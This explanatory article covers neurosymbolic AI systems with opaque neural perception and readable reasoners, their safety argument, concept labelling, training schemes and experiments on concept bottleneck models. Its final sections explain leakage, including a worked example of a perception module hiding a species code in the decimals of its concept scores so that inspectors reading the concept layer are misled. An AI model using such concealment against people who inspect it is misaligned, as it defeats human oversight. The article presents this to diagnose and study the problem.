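# AI systems with opaque perception and inspectable reasoning

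## What the design is and why it might make AI safer

An AI system with opaque perception and inspectable reasoning has two parts. A neural network takes in raw input, such as pixels, sound or text, and turns it into a list of named facts. A second program, simple enough for a person to read, turns those facts into a decision. The hope is that people can check how the system decides, even though they cannot check how it recognises things. Most such systems belong to neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with rules, logic and other explicit symbols. The usual reason for combining them, given in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025), is that neural networks handle images, sound and text well but are hard to interpret, while symbolic programs are easy to follow but cannot draw knowledge from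 raw data.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. In a two-part version, a neural network (the perception module) converts the camera image into two values, such as yes for "red light" and no for "pedestrian ahead". A rule then makes the car stop if either value is yes. Anyone can check how the rule led from these values to the decision to stop, though nobody can say in detail how the network got the values from the pixels. If the light was really green and the network mistook the low sun for a red lamp, an engineer who opens the log can see at once that the "red light" value is wrong and the rule doesn't need repair.

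A concept is a property, object or relation with a human name, such as "red light" or "pedestrian ahead". The concept layer is the set of concept values that the perception module outputs. The reasoner is the readable part that turns those values into a decision, and it may be a linear formula, a decision tree, a logic program or ordinary code. An intervention is when a person corrects a wrong concept value and the system recomputes its decision.

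In symbols the design is a chain, x → c → y, from input to concepts to answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write g for the perception module and f for the reasoner, and put a hat on whatever the model predicts, to tell it from the truth:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

A concept bottleneck model learns to predict named concepts ĉ from an input x using a function g, and then to predict its answer ŷ from those concepts alone using a function f. Concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches the true concepts c, and task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches the true answer y. To intervene on concept number j, a person overwrites ĉⱼ with cⱼ and runs f again. This changes only a number inside the model. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling does not cause arthritis but goes along with it, so correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve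 the model's arthritis grade.

It matters that the concepts are the only path from input to answer. Engineers can also train a network to predict the concepts and the answer separately from the same input (c ← x → y). Such a network still displays concepts, but editing them doesn't change the answer.

A concept bottleneck model has inspectable reasoning only if the step from concepts to answer is readable, and the literature does not always require this. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) allows that step to be either a linear layer or a black-box network, and Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for it when grading knee x-rays.

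### The bird photographs

The standard test for these models is CUB, a dataset of 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). Paid crowdworkers labelled each photograph using 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and belly colour, for example, has 15 options. In a model, they become concepts with names such as "has_wing_color_red" (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021).

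In Koh and colleagues' version, a photograph of a crow enters as 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. The perception module reduces these to 112 concept values, including one for black wings. For each of the 200 species, a linear formula multiplies every concept value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The model then picks the species with the highest score. If glare makes the perception module record the wings as white, a user who can't name the species can still correct the wing colour.

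Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes to 112 when they cleaned the labels. Each label had come from a single crowdworker who was not an expert, and one person's "red" belly was another's "rufous". They therefore took a majority vote within each species (if more than half the crows have black wings, all crows do) and kept the attributes that at least ten species share. As a result, a label now describes the species rather than the photograph, and it can be wrong for a young bird, a female with different plumage, or a bird whose belly is behind a branch. Every bird of a species also has the same 112 labels, so a network could score well on the concepts by recognising the species and outputting the labels that go with it. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, on which Koh and colleagues' bird network was pretrained, so some test photographs may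 have been in the network's training data. High scores on CUB deserve some caution for both reasons.

### Where the design comes from

The readable reasoning is the older half of the design. Programmers were writing expert systems, collections of hand-made if-then rules, by the 1970s, and in 1977 Margaret Boden asked for programs that are "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, collects her statement and later ones from safety engineers. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even very accurate ones, because nobody can prove that they will do well on every possible input. Two of the main worries about the two-part design also predate the deep networks it now relies on. Nusser conceded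 that readable methods usually predict less well, and Fox warned in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the designer's ability to foresee the conditions of use.

Expert systems could not process photographs. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues, working on faces, and Lampert and colleagues, working on animals, built models that first predicted named attributes from an image, then used those attributes to reach an answer. Koh and colleagues recount that neural networks going straight from image to answer soon became more accurate than these early models.

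The idea came back around 2018 in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. The most popular test was CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids with questions such as how many large metal cylinders there are. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) used one neural network to turn each image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position, and another to translate the question into a short program. Plain Python code then ran the program on the table. The system answered 99.8% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. The comparison with an earlier system, whose steps ran inside neural networks, is more relevant to safety. Even with 9,000 annotated programs to learn from, the earlier system recovered only about half of the correct programs, and it tended to reach right answers through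 long, incorrect programs.

In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) got 99.1% on the same test with a chain of small networks. The networks pass each other heat maps, so a person can watch the system's focus move across the image. But most of the networks also receive features of the image directly, so information can affect the answer without appearing in the maps.

Koh and colleagues then introduced a general method for adapting ordinary networks. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and, during training, penalised differences between that layer's outputs and the concept labels. The resulting networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on birds and knee x-rays, which did much to revive interest. In robotics, *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) applies a version of this design, placing symbolic planning between perception and movement so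 that software can check a plan against safety constraints before the robot carries it out.

### What "readable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates two meanings of interpretability. The first is transparency. In its strictest form, a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The second is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output with text, a heat map or an example of a similar case, while the model itself stays opaque. These explanations can be useful, but they need not describe how the model computed its output. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may get plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to explain decisions that disguised discrimination.

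*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues from this for abandoning such explanations where the stakes are high. A perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may well not, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Her alternative is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex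 and past offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The two-part design aims to make only the reasoner transparent. *Concept frustration* (2026) makes the same distinction among current methods, classing concept bottleneck models as interpretable by design and sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network after training, as post-hoc. A transparent reasoner is feasible only because of the concept layer. Lipton notes that people can make sense of a model's parts only if each input means something to them, and a single pixel does not. Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones is also strongest for tables of meaningful features, which the perception module produces. Readers learn nothing new about the perception module itself. Marra and colleagues note that the explanation is faithful to the symbolic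 computation but leaves open how the network arrived at its symbols.

A simple form also doesn't guarantee that a reasoner is readable. Lipton observes that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The bird classifier's linear formula has 112 weights for each of 200 species, 22,400 in all. Each weight is easy to interpret, such as how much black wings count towards "crow", but hardly anyone could hold the whole formula in mind or predict what a change to it would do.

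### The safety argument

None of this is yet a reason to call the design safe. The argument that it is needs six premises:

1. Harmful choices arise in the reasoner, and the perception module only recognises things.
2. Engineers can test that recognition as they would test any classifier, by comparing its outputs with correctly labelled examples.
3. The reasoner receives the named concepts and nothing else.
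4. Each concept value means what its name says.
5. People can read the reasoner and its concept values, notice what is wrong, and correct it.
6. The system stays accurate and capable enough to be worth using.

If all six premises hold, people can work out before the system acts which named circumstances lead to which decision, and can change a rule whose results they dislike. The next sections test each premise.

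If the argument works, this design lets developers enforce rules, such as one that makes a car stop for pedestrians. Developers mostly shape neural networks through rewards and penalties, but Marra and colleagues point out that these permit trade-offs and don't guarantee how a network will behave on future inputs. A network that has learned to weigh the risk to a pedestrian against arriving late may one day weigh them badly. Under the stop rule, the car stops whenever the input is "pedestrian ahead", regardless of the delay.

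Harm can also start in perception, however. If a car's perception module misses a pedestrian, the car will hit her even if its rule for stopping is flawless. The safety argument can still hold if recognition failures are ordinary errors that testing can find, and if only the readable reasoner can cause the worse kind of failure, in which the system registers the pedestrian and drives on. Whether the reasoner is the only possible cause depends on which concepts the designers choose for the perception module to report. If one of them is "safe to proceed", the opaque network is deciding whether to drive on.

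Testing recognition is familiar work, but it has a known weakness. Koh and colleagues caution that a model can score high on concept accuracy by using misleading cues if the test examples are skewed in the same way as the training examples. Rudin describes a medical case in which a neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which identified the equipment rather than the patient's condition.

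The premises about the concept layer matter most, because they let a reader of the rules draw conclusions about the whole system. If a value for "red light" also contains information that its name does not mention, which researchers call leakage, a person reading the rule sees only part of the rule the system follows. The symbol may also stand for the wrong thing. Marra and colleagues describe how a driving system could learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, a reasoning shortcut that goes unnoticed as long as the system should stop for both.

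Whether people can read and correct such a system depends heavily on its size. In 2013, MIRI asked whether a logical system that is transparent with 200 rules would still be transparent with 100,000, but gave no answer. One reply to a later question on the forum LessWrong, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, linked to an essay arguing that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than logic. The person who asked the question had guessed that neuro-symbolic systems were neglected because they might not be competitive enough.

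That guess has some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that concept bottleneck models are transparent by design but have traditionally needed a set of concepts that covers everything the task requires, and that they often lose accuracy when the concepts express too little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about machines in the physical world, where information can be lost when sensor data is turned into symbols and when symbols are turned into movement. These losses can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. For example, a car that had concepts for red lights and pedestrians but not for fallen trees would hit a fallen tree even though it followed its rules correctly.

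## Choosing concepts, a reasoner and a training scheme

The designer of such a system has to choose what form the concept values take, where their labels come from, what kind of program reasons over them, and how to train the perception and reasoning parts. These choices constrain one another. For instance, a hand-written rule about pedestrians needs a concept called "pedestrian", so the designer can't let a network choose the concepts.

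### The form of the concept layer

The simplest concept layer is a list of yes-or-no values. Anyone can read "red light: yes", and each value leaves little room for leakage. But the reasoner then treats a red light seen through fog exactly like one in plain view. Most systems therefore pass on a probability, such as 0.9 for "red light".

That number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the images that get 0.9 for "red light" should contain one. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of concept bottleneck models trained on complete sets of concept labels. On a measure where zero is perfect, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on four image datasets, including one where they recognised nearly every concept correctly. The reasoner also has to combine probabilities properly. If two independent events have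 probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability that both occur is 0.14, but Marra and colleagues point out that a generic neural network can learn to combine the two numbers in a way that breaks this rule.

Many models give the reasoner a logit, the unbounded score from which a network computes a probability, instead of the probability itself. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 5 to about 0.993. Logits make training easier, but a person who wants to enter "certainly yes" has no obvious number to type. Other models represent each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding, because a single number can't express shades of meaning, as Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. In the general scheme from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a scoring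 function reduces each embedding to one probability for display. The reasoner, however, works with the full embedding, most of which has no name, and this works against the aim of letting people read the reasoning.

Separate yes-or-no concepts can also contradict each other. If "red" and "blue" are two concepts, a model may assign both to a single-coloured wing. A single concept, "wing colour", that takes one of several values prevents this. Gao and colleagues also describe models that learn how concepts occur together, which could capture patterns such as birds with black wings often having black tails.

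A flat list of attributes works for a photograph of one bird or one knee, but not for a street scene, because a list containing "car", "truck" and "red" does not specify which vehicle is red. Such scenes need a table of objects, like the one in Yi and colleagues' question-answering system, and relations such as "in front of". The perception module then has to find and separate the objects before it can describe them, and it can make errors in that step too.

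### Where the labels come from

Expert labels are usually the most trustworthy and the hardest to get. The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used came with radiologists' readings of 18 features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For every feature except the narrowing, only one radiologist had read each image. The researchers dropped eight features that were too rare for the network to learn, each absent from at least 95% of the training images. Radiologists had also skipped most features in patients who never showed clear arthritis, and the researchers filled in the missing values with zeros. Zeros therefore partly indicate a low arthritis grade, which makes the grade easier to predict from the concepts than it would be in a clinic.

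Where no experts are available, a language model can propose the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses three kinds of prompt to have a language model list features of each class. Software then pools the lists, discards phrases longer than 30 characters and removes near-synonyms. Repeated runs produce lists that overlap only moderately and differ in wording and level of detail, so the vocabulary people later inspect depends partly on chance. Some proposals are useless for images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts proposed for photographs of skin lesions.

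People can screen such lists. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced two checks in which crowdworkers judged whether a concept describes real images of its class and whether the ten images the vision model ranks highest for a concept show it.

A second model usually labels images with the proposed concepts. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well a phrase fits an image. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about an image in words. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from all three with the reference labels of three datasets, using the datasets' own concept names. The table lists precision, the share of a model's labels that were correct, followed by recall, the share of the correct labels that the model found.

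| Labeller | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The models did worst on the simplest images, which showed coloured solids in an empty room. The researchers suspect that these images differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on. Whatever the reason, a model's good labels in one domain are no evidence that it will label another well.

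A system trained on poor concept labels can still do well on its task, so task accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. In the 2026 comparison by Debole and colleagues, a model trained on CLIP's scores identified bird species with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a model trained on human labels. The team also tested the concepts by measuring how often each model ranked an image that has a concept above one that lacks it. The model trained on human labels did so 97% of the time and the CLIP-trained model 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

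These three labellers are old by late 2026, and larger models probably do better, though how much better depends on the task. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) tested multimodal language models as video annotators and found a best accuracy of 61% on clips of television dialogue and 83% on TikTok videos. On the dialogue clips, labels from the most accurate set-up reversed the direction of one effect in a later statistical analysis. Errors that cluster in this way could also lead a reasoner to wrong conclusions.

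A few hundred expert labels can fix much of the problem. Debole and colleagues' 2026 method uses a vision model's internal representations of images, in which similar images lie close together. Experts label some images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to nearby images and estimates the uncertainty of each one. The experts then label the concepts with the highest uncertainty. With 340 labelled images, the method reached a concept F1 of 0.91 on the drawn shapes, compared with 0.57 for the best of three machine-labelled models. On skin lesions the scores were 0.67 and 0.42, and on birds 0.82 and 0.79. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the same number of labelled images did worse on all four datasets. A builder who relies on machine labels still needs some expert labels to check them against.

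De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from a network that already performs the task. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into many features, each active on few images. For each feature, the researchers give the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and the model proposes a name. Because the name is only a guess at what the feature responds to, they train a new concept layer instead of using the features as concepts. The layer learns from GPT-4.1's labels on about 1,000 images for each name. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts.

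Concepts found this way are easier for a network to learn. On bird images, the resulting model ranked images correctly for its own concepts 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a model whose concepts came from a language model's list. The tests also used machine labels, so they show that the labels are consistent and learnable, but not whether they are correct. The method also gives the builder less control over the vocabulary. A network trained to drive may have no single feature for "pedestrian", and a safety rule can't refer to a concept the system lacks.

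To save money, some builders assign each concept to certain classes and label it only in images of those classes. This defeats the purpose of using concepts, because a concept marked present only in pictures of crows is nearly the same as the label "crow". De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words in a bird model labelled this way, and it was still about as accurate as an ordinary network while using one or two "concepts" per prediction.

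### Linear formulas, trees and code

The usual reasoner is a linear formula like the bird classifier's, which is easy to train. To keep it readable, researchers push most of the weights to zero during training. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes, on average, to account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. When they held this number at five, their model identified 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the opaque network its concepts came from. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the figures were 72.2% and 76.2%. Keeping explanations short can reduce accuracy much more when the concepts are worse. Under the same limit, a model that learned its concepts from CLIP's scores identified only 58.1% of the birds correctly.

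Even a few weights can be hard to read. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) extends the driving rule with an exception: in an emergency, the car may pass a red light if no pedestrians are on the street. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a linear formula can express this as "stop if red light + 3 × pedestrian − 2 × emergency is greater than 0". The formula is correct, but a reader has to try the combinations to see what it does. A decision tree gives the same rule in the order a person would apply it. If there is a pedestrian, the car stops. If there is no pedestrian, it goes unless the light is red, and it passes a red light only in an emergency.

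Trees can also express rules that a linear formula cannot, such as one that applies when exactly one of two warning lights is on. But they grow quickly. A tree that distinguishes 200 bird species needs at least 200 end points, and one that combines many weak clues needs far more. Trees suit decisions with few outcomes and clear exceptions. Researchers have also extracted them from networks that play video games.

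Ordinary code can count, loop and do arithmetic, and engineers already know how to review and test it. But parts of a program can still be opaque. *DeepProbLog* (2018), which introduced a programming language that combines logic with neural networks, includes an addition program that leaves one step to neural networks. Given two digits and the carry from the previous column, they predict the next digit of the sum and the new carry. A reader can follow the program's outline, but the step that does the adding is as opaque as the perception module.

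### Logic programs and uncertain concepts

A logic program consists of rules about named things. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives a one-line rule for adding two handwritten digits. In words, if the first image shows the digit A and the second shows the digit B, then the sum of the images is A + B. A neural network identifies the digit in each image. To add longer numbers, a programmer writes another rule about tens and units and keeps the same network.

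The network gives probabilities, while the rule deals in definite digits. Probabilistic logic connects the two by considering every possible combination of concept values. If K stands for the rules, the probability of an answer y for an input x is

p(y | x; K) = (1/Zₓ) Σ_c 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] · p(c | x)

Here c runs over all assignments of values to the concepts, and p(c | x) is the probability that the perception module gives to c. The term 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] equals 1 if the assignment and the answer together satisfy the rules, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the concept assignments that yield the answer y under the rules, then divides by Zₓ so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

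Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5. It gives the second image 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 3. If the two readings are independent, there are four possible cases:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 8 |

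Two of the cases give a sum of 8, so the probability of 8 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Every case yields exactly one sum, so Zₓ is 1 and the formula needs no correction. The system answers 8, and a person can see that 0.56 of the 0.62 comes from reading the images as 3 and 5.

The same calculation lets the network learn digits from sums alone, without digit labels. If the correct sum is 8, training minimises the negative log of its probability, currently 0.62, by raising the probability of the cases that give 8. The case "3 and 5" supplies 0.56 of the 0.62, so it gets about 90% of the training signal, and "5 and 3" gets the rest. However, training also rewards wrong digit readings that produce the right sum.

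In probabilistic logic, an answer that contradicts the rules under every possible assignment has a probability of exactly zero, but a system can still choose an unsafe answer without breaking the rules. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network gives probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If these are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. But suppose there is no red light and the probability of a pedestrian is 0.4. The probability of "stop" is then 0.4, so a system that picks the likelier answer drives on. The builder has to decide separately how likely a pedestrian must be for the car to stop.

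The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Two digits have 100 possible combinations, but the 112 yes-or-no concepts of the bird classifier have 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³. No efficient general method is known for computing such sums exactly. DeepProbLog first converts the rules into a circuit that reuses repeated parts of the calculation, which often makes the sum manageable. But Marra and colleagues note that the circuit itself can grow exponentially. They also describe methods that compute upper and lower bounds on the probability and narrow the gap until time runs out. These bounds are useful for safety because a car could stop whenever the upper bound on the probability of danger is too high.

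Marconato and colleagues compare three alternatives. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, which avoids the sum, but two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can then give different results. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer to the nearest concept values that would explain it, and trains the perception module on those. The semantic loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules, and then discards the rules. It takes little compute to run, but the finished system has no readable reasoner and no guarantee that its outputs obey the rules, so it does not suit this design.

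### Three ways to train the parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the perception module g and the reasoner f on labelled examples (x, c, y). Training is meant to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. L_C is the loss on the concepts, and L_Y is the loss on the answer.

- **Independent training** chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The reasoner learns from the true concepts and meets the module's imperfect predictions only when the system is in use.
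- **Sequential training** chooses g in the same way, then freezes it and chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The reasoner can learn which concept predictions to distrust.
- **Joint training** chooses both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where L_C is summed over the concepts and λ sets how much they matter.

Under the first two schemes, the perception module is trained only to match the concept labels. Joint training also optimizes it for whatever helps the reasoner get the answer right, which encourages leakage. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose concept units have names that training doesn't enforce. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The bird value applies to each of 112 concepts, so together the concepts count about as much as the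 answer.

A reasoner with hand-written rules needs no training, so only the perception module g has to be trained. The builder can train it on concept labels or, as in the addition example, on correct answers alone, by passing the training signal through the rules. Marra and colleagues stress that the rules don't have to be differentiable (smooth enough for the usual training method to pass through them), because several techniques can turn an ordinary solver's output into a training signal. The builder can therefore keep the rules in plain code and still train g on answers.

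### The founding experiment

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. In the first, a network used ten concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays of 4,172 patients. The second was the CUB bird task. For comparison, they trained networks of the same kind without concept labels, then tested how well a linear formula could recover the concepts from the networks' internal activity.

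| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, in grades for the answer and in standard deviations for the concepts. Adding the concept layer did not increase the answer error on the knees. The sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, independent and sequential training added between six and seven percentage points of error, and joint training avoided most of that increase. The low concept error on birds is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 112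 values for any bird are "no", so a model that always answered "no" would usually be right.

The researchers then simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its reasoner had learned from true concepts. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its own concepts had drifted too far from them. Corrections were also less effective when a linear formula replaced the small neural network as the knee reasoner, and the researchers could not say why. This is a problem for the design because the linear formula is the reasoner that people can read.

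On birds, the researchers corrected related concepts together, so that one correction fixed, for example, everything about wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. The joint model passed logits to its reasoner, so correcting a concept meant setting its logit to an extreme value from the training data. Switching to probabilities made corrections work better, but raised the error before any correction from 19.9% to 22.4%. No person took part in these tests, which assume an expert who never misidentifies a feature and, on birds, rely on the species-wide labels.

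In a final test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, so that robins seen against the sky might reappear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the concept models still got between 48% and 50% wrong. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the models were less likely to confuse it with any one background. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not bring the same benefit.

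They took low concept error as a sign that a model's concepts match the human ones. Within a year, however, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* traced concept predictions back to the input pixels and found that the predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Espinosa Zarlenga reviews further studies in which concept probabilities and logits gave the reasoner information about other concepts or the answer. Some of the joint model's four-point lead over sequential training on birds may therefore come from this extra information rather than from better use of wing colours and beak shapes. Independent training limits the extra information, but in Espinosa Zarlenga's own tests on CUB it lost more accuracy than joint training when concepts were missing.

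## Testing whether concepts carry hidden information

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) illustrate leakage with cats and dogs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the presence of both features doesn't show which animal it is. But a perception module that recognises the animal can score fur slightly higher than tail for a cat, and tail slightly higher than fur for a dog, and the reasoner then compares the two scores to name the right animal. A person who checks the concept layer sees "fur: yes, tail: yes" in both cases, which is correct but doesn't explain the answer. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat leakage as a problem of trust because people take the predicted concepts as the rationale for the answer.

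### Two forms of leakage

The definitions use mutual information, I(A;B), the number of bits that knowing A tells about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated, and one bit if A settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the value that the perception module gives it, and Y the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage about another concept j from leakage about the answer:

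I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)  (another concept)

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)  (the answer)

The right-hand sides account for the information a concept legitimately carries. If birds with black wings often have black tails, even the true value for the wings gives some information about the tail, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. The same holds for information about the answer, such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog in a collection that is half of each. The true value of "fur" is always yes, so it carries no information about the animal. If a module gives fur a score of 0.97 for every cat and 0.95 for every dog, the score leaks one bit, which is enough to identify the animal.

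Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives a leakage score for each concept, but a score of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaks. The module can spread hidden information over several concepts, so that it appears only when the reasoner compares them. The score can also be zero when the module often gets a concept wrong, because the legitimate information it loses can cancel out the extra information it leaks.

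### How little room a message needs

Every bird has feathers, a bill and two wings, so the true values of these three concepts don't help identify a species. If the perception module scores each concept between 0.90 and 0.99, a person reads all three as "present". But the second decimal of each score can take ten values, so together the scores can carry 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different messages, five times the number of species in CUB. For example, the scores 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97 could stand for species 137.

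A simple reasoner can decode this. Let s be the three scores and pₖ the three code numbers for species k. The squared distance between them is |s|² − 2pₖ·s + |pₖ|², where pₖ·s means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The term |s|² is the same for every species, so the closest code belongs to the species with the highest value of 2pₖ·s − |pₖ|². That is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, a kind of linear formula that people consider readable. The weights for species 137 are 1.82, 1.86 and 1.94. Those for every other species also lie between 1.80 and 1.98, so a person reading them wouldn't suspect a code.

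Joint training would reward such a code. The usual loss for a concept is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the module gives to the correct value. If the module gives 0.99 to all three concepts, their losses add up to 0.03. If it spreads its scores evenly between 0.90 and 0.99, they add up to about 0.17 on average. A reasoner that has to guess among 200 species has a loss of ln 200, or 5.3, on the answer. The code therefore adds 0.14 to the concept loss and can reduce the answer loss by up to 5.3. Koh and colleagues also gave each bird concept only a hundredth of the answer's weight, which makes the added concept loss matter even less. Training may never find a code this neat, but a cruder one would also lower the total loss.

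Rounding every score to yes or no removes the decimals, but the rounded values can still carry a message. Naming one of 200 species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so eight of the 112 concepts, at up to one bit each, are enough. Suppose a module used eight concepts as a species number and predicted the other 104 perfectly. About half of the eight values would be right by chance, so the module would get about four of the 112 values wrong, or 3.6%. Koh and colleagues' independently trained module got 3.4% wrong, so average concept accuracy could not have ruled out such a code. There is no sign that the module used one, and a code would have been of little use, because the true values of the 112 concepts already identify the species.

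### The first experiments

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tests each of the ten knee x-ray concepts separately. For each concept, it compares a jointly trained model that has only that concept in its concept layer with a predictor that receives only the concept's true value. A single concept contains limited information about arthritis, and the predictors' errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they used. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower. Joint training had evidently encoded most of the information about the arthritis grade in whatever concept value was available.

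The sequentially trained models had errors between 0.56 and 0.76, which the team considered similar to those of the true-concept predictors. Still, their errors were lower on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Some of this difference may be harmless, because a score can express the size of a bone spur more finely than a radiologist's label, which has only a few categories.

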